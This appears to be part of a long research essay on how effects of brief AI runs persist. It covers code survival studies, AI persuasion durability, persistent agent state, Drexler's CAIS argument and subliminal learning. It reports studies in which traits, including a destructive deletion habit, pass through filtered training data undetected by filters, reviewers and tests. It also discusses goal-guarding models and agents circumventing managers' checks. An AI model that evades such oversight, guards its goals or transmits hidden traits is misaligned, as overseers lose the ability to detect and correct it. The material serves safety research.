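A goal-guarding model might choose the immediate reward too, if it thought its choice could lead to retraining. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" for cases like this. Developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An on-episode reward seeker has little reason to refuse, but an AI that wants to remain in use has good reason to. An AI that doubts the offer might refuse regardless of its goals, so developers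 would first need a record of telling their models the truth.

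## How code, designs and persuasive text keep having effects

Even if an experiment showed that the payroll agent cares about nothing beyond its twenty minutes, its script would still run next year. How long an artifact keeps having effects depends largely on what people and machines do with it after the process stops. Researchers have started to measure this for AI-written code and chatbot conversations.

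### Four ways to outlast a process

The simplest is execution. The payroll script goes on paying people every night until someone takes it off the schedule or the machine fails.

Copying makes an artifact harder to stop. If a company sends a faulty script to three subsidiaries, fixing the original leaves three faulty copies in use, and head office may not know where they all are. Most artifacts spread because people find them useful, though some, such as the Slammer worm, copy themselves.

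Other work can also come to depend on an artifact. Say the finance department builds a budgeting tool that reads the script's output. The missing overtime makes labour costs look too low, and the company may sign contracts at prices based on those figures. Deleting the script would break the budgeting tool, and correcting it would not cancel the contracts.

Finally, an artifact can change what people believe. The agent might leave a note that it tested the script on old time sheets and found no errors. A manager who reads the note may stop spot-checking payslips, and may still not check them long after losing the note. But a belief, unlike a script, can fade without anyone deciding to remove it.

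### How long AI-written code lasts

Ordinary code often lasts for years. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) cites an earlier study of 89 long-lived projects in which the median line lasted about 2.4 years. In every project, lines were most likely to disappear when young. If scripts behave like lines, a script that has survived its first year is more likely to survive another year than a new script is to survive its first.

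Some people expected AI-written code to be short-lived. The software analytics company GitClear had reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers were reverting or rewriting a growing share of new lines within two weeks. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether code from AI agents is "disposable" in this sense. Their sample was 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers had accepted) in 215 open-source projects. They tracked each line until someone changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, so every line had at least five months in which it could be changed or deleted.

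They separated "supervised assistants", mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, from Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks with less supervision. The results depend on how one counts:

| Share of lines later modified | Supervised assistants | Devin | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pull request counts equally | 24.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% |
| Every line counts equally | 23.3% | 23.6% | 30.1% |

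When pull requests were counted equally, a line from a supervised assistant that had not yet been modified was 24% less likely to be modified at any given moment than such a line written by a human in the same project. When lines were counted equally, the estimate was 20% less likely, but the uncertainty ranged from 40% less likely to 7% more likely. The difference is therefore not reliable under the second method, even though the raw percentages still look far apart.

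The reason is that a few enormous pull requests dominate the line count. Devin's largest one contributed 41.6% of all its lines. Rahman and colleagues imagine a project that receives 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody touches. Counted by line, 91% of the code changed, but counted by pull request, only 1% did. Counting by pull request is right for describing a typical contribution, and counting by line is right for describing the bulk of the code.

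The 24% figure also calls for caution because the supervised assistants' pull requests tended to be more recent than the human ones. The gap between assistants and humans appeared only after the first two weeks. When Rahman and colleagues compared only code from the same project and month, the gap nearly disappeared, although few projects had enough of both kinds of code for a precise estimate. The data therefore provide little evidence that AI code is disposable, and only weak evidence that it outlasts human code.

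The same team, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), came to a similar view after a much more thorough check in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to follow a line that moves within a file. For supervised assistants, they found that the assistants' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions, changed sooner in one, and showed no difference in 19. For Devin, they found no difference in 40 of 44.

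### What a surviving line says about harm

These figures don't measure harm. People modify code to repair it, add features or keep up with changes elsewhere, and a faulty line can survive because nobody has noticed the fault. The payroll script's overtime line, for example, would count as surviving for all five years.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code written by AI agents and by people in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Like Rahman and colleagues, they found no significant difference in how soon agent and human lines changed overall. But agent lines underwent corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

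The 49% estimate has an uncertainty range of 5% to 112%, and it relies on a judgment about which changes count as corrective. Xia and Miller classified changes with a set of rules and used a language model for unclear cases. In their re-analysis, Rahman and colleagues had three language models classify the changes and corrected for the models' errors. They found that about 24% of the changes fixed a defect, whether the original code came from supervised assistants, Devin or people. When they applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the classifier. It is still unclear whether agent code needs more repairs than human code.

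In the re-analysis, people made 87.7% of the later changes to agent-written code, counted by commit (a saved set of changes). When an agent made a change, it was nearly always the agent that had written the code. Devin typically returned to its own code within about three days, often to continue the same task, while Copilot's changes to its own code typically came six weeks later. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes to agent-written lines, but they had selected projects where agents were in sustained use. In both cases, a short run leads to a good deal of work by people long after the run has ended.

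### How long defects last

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked whether defects introduced by AI coding assistants remained in the code. The researchers collected about 302,600 commits that AI assistants had written or helped to write in 6,299 public projects, and ran automatic checking tools on the code before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to the AI if it appeared only afterwards and on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such problems and could track 464,900 of them to the latest version of the project, where 22.7% were still present.

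An issue's age made surprisingly little difference to whether it remained. Of the issues introduced more than nine months earlier, 22.8% remained, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would have been left. Developers seem to either remove a problem fairly soon or leave it alone, much as new lines of code are the most likely to be deleted. But the groups contain different issues from different periods, so this interpretation is tentative.

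Most of the surviving issues are probably harmless. Code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, accounted for 89.3% of everything the tools found. A typical example is an unused variable.

Another 6.0% were correctness issues and 4.7% were security issues, and some of these matter more. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In another project, Devin added a web request without a time limit in December 2024, so the program may wait forever if the server doesn't answer. That line was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

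The 22.7% figure can also miss serious faults. Checking tools look for known patterns in the code, so they could miss an error in the overtime calculation if the code is tidy but applies the wrong rule. The tools also report some problems that aren't real. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the reported issues were real. If someone deleted a whole file, its issues counted as gone, even if nobody had noticed them.

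Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, because people may use AI without leaving a trace in a project's records. We therefore can't tell from their data whether AI-written defects last unusually long. Human-written defects do last a long time. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a large 2017 study in which security bugs had a median life of 438 days, and *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an average of 511 days for vulnerabilities in JavaScript projects. Studies usually measure these lifetimes from the change that caused a bug to the change that fixed it, so they leave out bugs that nobody has found. AI tools that search old code may shorten these lifetimes.

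### A design error that mattered 40 years later

Steel and concrete are harder to change than software. The effects of a design last as long as whatever people build from it. Engineers plan for this by choosing a design life, the period for which a structure should remain fit for use with ordinary maintenance. Unlike the time limit on an AI process, a design life does not shut anything down when it ends. People often keep using the structure because replacing it is expensive and they have arranged other things around it. This is called lock-in, and it gets stronger as more work comes to depend on the original design.

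The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis is a well-documented example, though no AI system was involved. PBS's *I-35W Bridge Collapse* (2008) dates the design to 1963. On August 1, 2007, during the evening rush hour, the bridge fell into the Mississippi, killing 13 people and injuring 145.

The NTSB (2008), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to the steel gusset plates that connected the beams of the bridge's frame. The design firm had made an error, and its quality control had not ensured that anyone did the necessary calculations. According to an engineering text hosted by UNC Charlotte, the critical plates were about 13 mm thick when they should have been 25 mm.

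Those plates held for about four decades, while modifications made the bridge substantially heavier. On the day of the collapse, a contractor was preparing to pour concrete, and more than 577,000 pounds (about 260 tonnes) of construction materials and vehicles stood near where the bridge failed, according to Transport Topics' *Engineering Cited in Minn. Bridge Failure*. The NTSB concluded that the plates gave way under the combined weight of the modifications, the traffic and the construction load.

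Unlike the payroll script, which does a little harm on every night shift, the bridge did no comparable harm for 40 years and then collapsed, killing 13 people. Its long record of safe use was therefore poor evidence that the design was sound. The error also became more dangerous as people continued to depend on the bridge, because each modification added weight to plates that were already too thin. Fixing the error in 1963 would have taken a different number on a drawing and some more steel, but once the bridge was open it would have meant strengthening the joints of an eight-lane road bridge. ENR's *NTSB Cites Gussets and Loads in Collapse* adds that the structure was non-redundant, so the failure of one critical part could bring down the rest.

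The bridge had also outlasted the record of its design. Before the final findings, the Los Angeles Times' *I-35W bridge part designed too thin* reported that investigators had not found the designer's original calculations and did not know how the error had got through review. An AI agent's work is easier to reconstruct if the company using it keeps the logs, but the company would have to keep them for as long as it uses the product.

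Copying matters for designs too. After the collapse, the NTSB's staff recommended inspecting 465 other American bridges of similar design, though a similar design need not contain the same error. The case gives an idea of how long a design error can matter, but we can't judge from it how often design errors matter, because it is a single case that became famous for going wrong.

### How long persuasion lasts

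Persuasive text can keep having effects because it may remain online for new people to read, and because people who have already read it may keep the opinions it gave them. Most research on AI persuasion is about these changed opinions.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had chatbots argue for assigned positions on British political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the effect was the difference in ratings between people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot and people who had not. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, but between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained one month after participants talked with GPT-4o.

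A conversation with GPT-4o was also about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model wrote. But the message is an artifact that anyone can post for thousands of people to read, whereas a conversation takes a new run of the system for each person. The one-month figures are for conversations, so we can't infer from them how long the effect of a written message lasts.

A later experiment followed people for much longer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 gave new ratings, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect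 had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

AI persuasion outlasted human persuasion, but not by much. The remaining AI effect was 14% of the original, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues registered their main experiments in advance but not the follow-up, which left more room for choices made after seeing the data. But people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a person, so different dropout rates probably don't explain the result.

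Taken together, the one-month and ten-month results suggest that the fading slows down. If opinions kept losing about 60% of the remaining effect every month, then after ten months the fraction left would be

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001

and an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001 points. The actual figure of 1.9 is more than a thousand times larger. The two experiments used different models and different participants, so nobody should fit a precise curve through them. But a simple half-life estimated from the first month would badly understate what is left at the end of the year.

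### Actions can outlast the beliefs behind them

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour in that project. In one experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on these later donations.

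The null result is good evidence that a single conversation did not create a large, lasting habit of giving. But a short-lived change of mind can have a permanent result if the person acts on it in time. The charity received the first donation and can spend it even if the donor no longer remembers why they gave it. A vote, a resignation or a signed contract would also outlast the change of mind that led to it.

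Researchers cannot infer how people will act from how their opinions change. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to encourage people to sign real petitions. In one experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. It is therefore risky to assume that effects on behaviour fade at the same rate as effects on opinions.

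### Small studies of moral judgment

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short conversation can change moral views, which might be expected to resist persuasion better than views on policy. The study had 53 participants, 47 of whom returned after about two weeks. Each person rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and four with a chatbot that talked about something else.

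When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. It argued for a stricter view with only 26 of the people in the follow-up, and their average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings in the control cases barely changed.

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the second and third ratings did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. This is a weakness in the design, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway, which would look like successful persuasion in both directions. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out, but 47 people from one university's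 recruitment pool are too few to settle how long moral persuasion lasts.

Two other studies with two-week follow-ups had mixed results. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), one chatbot argued that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, and another argued for doing whatever has the best consequences overall. The first chatbot's influence had partly faded after two weeks, while the second's had not measurably changed. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), some of the 400 participants had a conversation with an AI designed to make them more aware that they could be wrong. The effect was virtually unchanged after 14 days.

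These moral studies, however, followed their participants for only two weeks. In the political experiments, much of the persuasive effect had faded after one month, and more had faded after ten. The moral studies' results are therefore compatible with permanent change, but also with an effect that mostly disappears within months.

### Why some effects fade and others don't

How long an effect lasts depends on the kind of artifact. Most political persuasion fades within a year, and half of all ordinary lines of code disappear within about two and a half years, but for different reasons. An opinion can fade without something to renew it, such as another conversation with the same chatbot, while code and bridges stay in use until somebody changes or removes them.

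The averages for code may not apply to the payroll script, because the studies of AI-written code selected active projects, where developers were constantly reading and changing things. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in files with many recent changes were modified sooner, and that a file's size and recent history were better predictors of modification than the words in its code. The payroll script sits in a folder that nobody has a reason to open, so the script and its mistake about overtime may well last longer than the typical line in an open-source project.

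## When the output is another AI system

The payroll script can respond to a repair only in ways that the agent built in before it stopped. If a bounded process instead leaves behind something that can learn, plan or produce further artifacts, adaptation continues after the process ends.

Suppose the payroll agent sets up a nightly job that starts a new agent to work out the wages, instead of writing a script to do it. Each new agent runs for at most twenty minutes. It usefully adjusts its method when the time sheets change format, but it might also look for a way around a check that a manager adds to hold back unusual payments.

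The agent could also spend its twenty minutes writing thousands of worked payslips that the company later uses to train a small payroll model. The examples can sit on a disk for a year, with nothing running, and then affect every payslip the model produces.

Or the agent might leave notes and reusable procedures, often called skills, for later runs. A note such as "overtime checked, no need to test again" would pass the original mistake on to every agent that trusts it.

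Undoing these takes different steps. Taking the job off the schedule stops the nightly agents. Deleting the notes protects the next run, unless an agent has copied them elsewhere. But deleting the payslips does not change a model the company has already trained on them.

### What survives a run

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that an agent can be unsafe even when its current instructions are harmless and its current actions are authorized, because information stored in one run can influence or authorize actions in another. Those two conditions would be enough if the agent forgot everything when its task ended, as designers usually assume. Ding and colleagues call agents whose state persists "always-on", even if they run for only a few minutes a day.

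Persistent state comes in several kinds. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) separate conversation context, memory of past episodes, resumable task records, learned skills and lasting authority, and warn against treating them as interchangeable. Ding and colleagues also include triggers, which determine when an agent acts unprompted. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, include the model's own parameters. For the nightly payroll agents, these might look as follows:

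| What survives | Example | Possible later problem |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary of March's working hours | A later agent trusts it over newer time sheets |
| Skill | An overtime procedure that worked once | A later agent uses it in a week with a public holiday |
| Task record | "12 of 40 payslips sent" | The count is wrong and some people get paid twice |
| Trigger | "Start when a time sheet arrives" | A corrected time sheet sets off a second payment |
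| Authority | A stored bank password | It still works after the company meant to withdraw access |
| Model parameters | Weights adjusted on last year's payslips | There is no single entry to delete |

State that was harmless when an agent stored it can become dangerous through reuse. Chen and colleagues describe how an observation can turn into evidence, then an instruction, then a rule and finally permission to use a tool. For example, an agent might note that a manager approved a late payment by email. A later agent summarizes several such notes as "this manager approves payments by email", and a third turns the summary into a procedure that pays when an email arrives. Anyone who can forge the manager's address can now take money from the company, although each agent's action looked reasonable.

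Repair is harder than prevention here, because deleting the original note leaves the summary and the procedure in place. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and found plenty of work on keeping bad state out or blocking its immediate effects, but little on repairing what agents had already derived from it.

Some bounded tasks exist mainly to change later runs. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls these lifecycle tasks. Correcting a preference that will apply to all future reports is a lifecycle task, even if it takes less than a minute, whereas preparing one report is an ordinary task.

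### Bounded links in an unbounded chain

In a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler considers AI systems that build other AI systems and argues that optimizing a system for a bounded task "is itself a bounded task". Designing a good translator with a fixed amount of computing power and a deadline does not require open-ended activity in the world. The same is true of designing a system that designs translators, and of designing the system that designs that one. Drexler calls the apparent regress "loopy, not infinite", because the systems that develop services are themselves services.

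This argument is convincing for each individual task. A system whose goal is to deliver a translator by Friday has no more use for next year's resources than the translator does. But a chain of processes can continue indefinitely even if every process in it stops. If each nightly payroll agent starts the next one, five years of twenty-minute runs add up to about 25 days of computation, and no run's time limit prevents another from following it. If each run may start two successors, there can be 1,024 runs in the tenth generation. The runs multiply like copies of a self-copying program, except that each can also differ from the one before it.

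Small changes can accumulate in the same way. If each system can make its successor at most 10% better at some task, fifty generations can still produce a 117-fold improvement. But a chain can also die out. If each link passes on a fixed fraction ρ of some effect, then after n links the remaining fraction is

ρ^n

which shrinks towards zero when ρ is below 1 and grows without limit when ρ is above 1. A time limit on each process determines neither ρ nor n.

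Drexler's argument about bounded optimization is a reason to expect that a system designing AI won't pursue distant goals of its own. It applies much less to the systems that result, and he does not claim that the chain as a whole is bounded. He expects automated research to increase progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound". He also grants that AI development services would make it easier to build general-purpose agents, which he thinks people will probably do unless someone actively prevents it.

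### Research that does not touch the world directly

Drexler also argues that people can leave most basic research to machines without slowing it down or giving up safety, because its outputs "need not directly affect the world". Basic research here means work on algorithms, training methods and reusable components. Applications, such as a payroll service, do affect people, and developing them often requires a lot of human involvement.

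The argument depends heavily on the word "directly". A training method has no effect until someone uses it, but developers make methods and components for others to build on. Suppose an automated research system writes a tool that prepares training data, and the tool silently drops any record that runs past midnight. A payroll model trained with the tool never learns about late overtime, and neither does a hospital scheduling model built by another company. The research system had no direct contact with the payroll or the hospital, and it finished long before either model existed.

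Drexler replies that people can inspect the work between stages. He distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. Participants work inside the research loop and may slow it down. Other people can guide the research from outside the loop by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it from there by watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components. Because the product is separate from the process that made it, testers can also examine it on its own, and independent AI systems can look for faults in it.

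A staged process has an advantage over a single agent that rewrites itself in secret. The company could freeze one night's payroll agent and test it for a month before letting it build a successor. But the inspection has to detect whatever passes from one stage to the next. Drexler notes that a component cannot transfer information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. He also lists distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, as a way to limit how much information a system contains. Even if both points are true, a component could still pass on something it does have without any inspector noticing.

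Separate services may also have a common origin. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report gave the post's author the impression that developers would train a model from scratch for each task. In practice, a payroll service and the system that generates its training data may well be adapted from the same model, which affects what one can pass to the other.

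### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
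2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 378, 232, 489.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a "student", usually a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

After training, the student often names the teacher's favorite animal. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the open model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, and in 50.4% afterward. Other experiments have found the effect with code and written reasoning instead of numbers.

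### Why the filter did not remove it

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem from Cloud and colleagues. If a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own training objective.

A simplified version shows why. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + d the teacher's weights, where d is the small change that made the teacher love owls. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix that describes how the output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

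ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's change is

d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

and a square can't be negative. So the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all, even if the input is a list of numbers. Removing inputs that mention owls doesn't alter this for the remaining ones. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument gives no guarantee in that case.

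The theorem does not establish how far the student moves, or whether it moves far enough to start naming owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on a model much like adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal activations. This vector makes the model favour cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model produces. When the student learns to produce similar numbers, it acquires a similar vector and, with it, the preference for cats. To test this, they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the data, which eliminated nearly all of the effect in the student.

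A teacher model's preference can be present in the statistics of a whole collection of number lists even when no individual list contains anything for a filter to find. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted how often a biased teacher's answers began with each number, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In small models from the Pythia family, these random lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer. In another family, OLMo, they produced only 5–36%, and earlier experiments with larger models suggest that the order of the numbers matters more in those models.

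### How much the shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between models with the same base, which suggested a simple precaution: use different base models for the system that generates the data and the one that learns from it. Tang and colleagues tested this with several versions of Pythia. They counted how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on unbiased numbers:

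| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a very large difference when the student learns from numbers. Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

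The precaution looks weaker for another common kind of distillation, in which the student writes text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. In that setting, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. This transfer is also easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include those for words like "bear" even if the text never mentions a bear. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the training signal.

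Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable route. They trained their student models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, weak with very small or very large ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. It also largely vanished when they changed the wording of the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, between training and testing. For the student that preferred wolves, removing that prompt reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%.

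Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect is not confined to LoRA. But Nief and colleagues are right that transfer is erratic. Anyone trying to plant a preference this way would often fail, but a developer trying to keep one out couldn't count on the transfer failing.

### From favourite animals to deleted files

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a habit that, unlike a liking for wolves, could do harm in a payroll system. They trained a teacher agent to delete things, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. They discarded any plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool, and trained a student on the rest.

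They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a milder action such as archiving. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the style of the training data, which taught students to act at once instead of investigating. A comparison student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same style, chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials.

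In a simulated environment where the actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's runs irreversibly destroyed something, versus 11.2% for the comparison student and 6.4% for the original model. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always complied, but this safeguard depends on someone anticipating the danger.

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs of the same experiment gave destructive rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Dang and colleagues also added an AI reviewer, which read 1,200 plans that had passed the word filter and rejected one. Removing that plan did not reduce the average transfer.

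The filter may even have helped transmit the habit. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none from the comparison teachers, so the surviving plans covered a skewed selection of tasks. A reviewer could approve every remaining plan and still miss the skew. But this can't be the full explanation, because the habit also transferred in larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted it.

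### Ten generations of numbers

Vo and colleagues extended the experiment into a chain. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the teacher's filtered numbers. They used that student's numbers to train another fresh copy, and continued for ten generations. Only the original teacher trained on text about owls.

The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across three such chains, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained base model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. Each student kept about 86% of its predecessor's rate in the early generations and about 93% in the later ones, so ρ in the formula for chains was below 1 but rising. At a constant 86%, the tenth generation would have been at about 14%.

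These chains are not typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter. With another teacher, which answered mostly in words, so little data passed that the preference disappeared. Each student also started from the same base model, so changes to the weights could not accumulate across generations. A developer who kept training a single model on its own output might get a different result. Vo and colleagues cite a related experiment on seven traits, in which the traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare cases where a trait grew stronger, the writing also got worse.

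The chains also show that a test between stages can mislead. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the three tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so a tester who left out the prompt would have passed them all. But the students' internal activations still differed from the base model's in the same direction as the original teachers' did. When the researchers added the students' difference to an unmodified base model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, even without the system prompt.

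Testing only for the expected trait can also fail. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up a preference related to the teacher's rather than the same one. Nief and colleagues similarly found that models trained on a preference for wolves often named the wolverine.

Inspectors have better methods than reading the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) looks for text that describes the hidden trait in a set of training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without needing the data. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations and keeping a record of which models a system learned from. With such a record, the payroll company could check whether the model that calculates its wages descends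 from one later found to be unsafe.

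## How many small AI contributions add up in shared systems

The effects of bounded runs can also add up without the runs forming a chain. Suppose the payroll company lets coding agents maintain all its software, and over a year they make 1,000 small changes. Each change comes from a run of a few minutes and looks harmless to the person who approves it. But the changes have a joint effect, and a time limit on each run doesn't restrict how they combine.

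### Addition, thresholds and interactions

Some effects simply add up. If every change makes the nightly payroll run 15 seconds longer, 100 changes make it 25 minutes longer.

Now suppose the bank stops accepting payments at 6 a.m. and the run used to finish at 2 a.m. The first 960 changes use up those four hours without delaying anyone's wages, and the 961st makes everyone's wages late. This is a threshold effect. The 961st change is no worse than the others, so a reviewer who examined it on its own would find nothing wrong.

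Changes can also interact. Say the payroll script needs the length of each shift in minutes, but the time sheets give it in hours. One agent changes the time sheets to give minutes. On the same afternoon, another agent changes the script to multiply by 60. Either change alone would have solved the problem, but with both, the script pays everyone 60 times what they are owed.

Environmental regulators have worked with these distinctions for decades. *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which advises US agencies on environmental reviews, illustrates addition with an aquifer that farms, households and factories all draw on. Its example of interaction is a river that receives both nutrients and heated water, which together cause an algal bloom that removes more oxygen than the two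 would separately. Effects can also be countervailing, meaning the total harm is smaller than the sum of the individual harms.

According to the handbook, effects accumulate when a second disturbance reaches a site before the ecosystem has recovered from the first. In software, effects likewise accumulate when new faults arrive faster than people repair them.

### Why judging each act alone can go wrong

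In 1966 the economist Alfred Kahn described what he called the tyranny of small decisions, using the loss of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, as his example. As Odum (1982) recounts in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, most residents would have preferred to keep the trains, but they ended the service through many separate decisions to travel by car, bus or plane. Each traveller chose only how to make one trip, and nobody faced the choice of whether the town should keep its trains.

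Kahn makes this point more generally in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). If 100 consumers each choose x, the market delivers 100x, but the same consumers might have voted against 100x if given that choice.

One can doubt the Ithaca example, because residents could say they wanted a railway without paying the high cost of running it. They made a collective mistake only if they would have been willing to pay what the trains cost. But this objection is weaker where small decisions harm people who had no part in making them.

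Odum, an environmental scientist, applied Kahn's idea to such cases. Between 1950 and 1970, almost half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared. Nobody planned this, but landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, one at a time. Canals, roads and wells, also added one at a time, harmed the Florida Everglades, and in 1982 Odum could not see how anyone would reverse the damage. He thought higher levels of government should make the large decision explicitly, but observed that they often left it to lower levels by default.

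People can know the combined effect of many small acts and still think that their own acts don't matter. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines 1,000 torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of 1,000 victims. No victim can feel the difference that one press makes, but after 1,000 presses they are all in agony. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if its own effect is imperceptible. Similarly, if 1,000 software changes each round a worker's weekly pay down by one cent, the worker won't notice any single change, but together they cost the worker $10 a week.

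Thresholds are easier to handle one act at a time. In 2011 the philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that an act that usually makes no difference can still have a bad expected effect, because it may have a small chance of triggering a large harm. An agent that doesn't know how close the payroll run is to the bank's deadline should treat another 15 seconds of delay as a small risk to everyone's wages. But it can only do this if it knows there is a deadline.

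### A legal rule for adding up

From 1978, a rule required US federal agencies to add up the effects of separate actions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) defines a cumulative impact as the result of adding an action's effect to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who takes them. It can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

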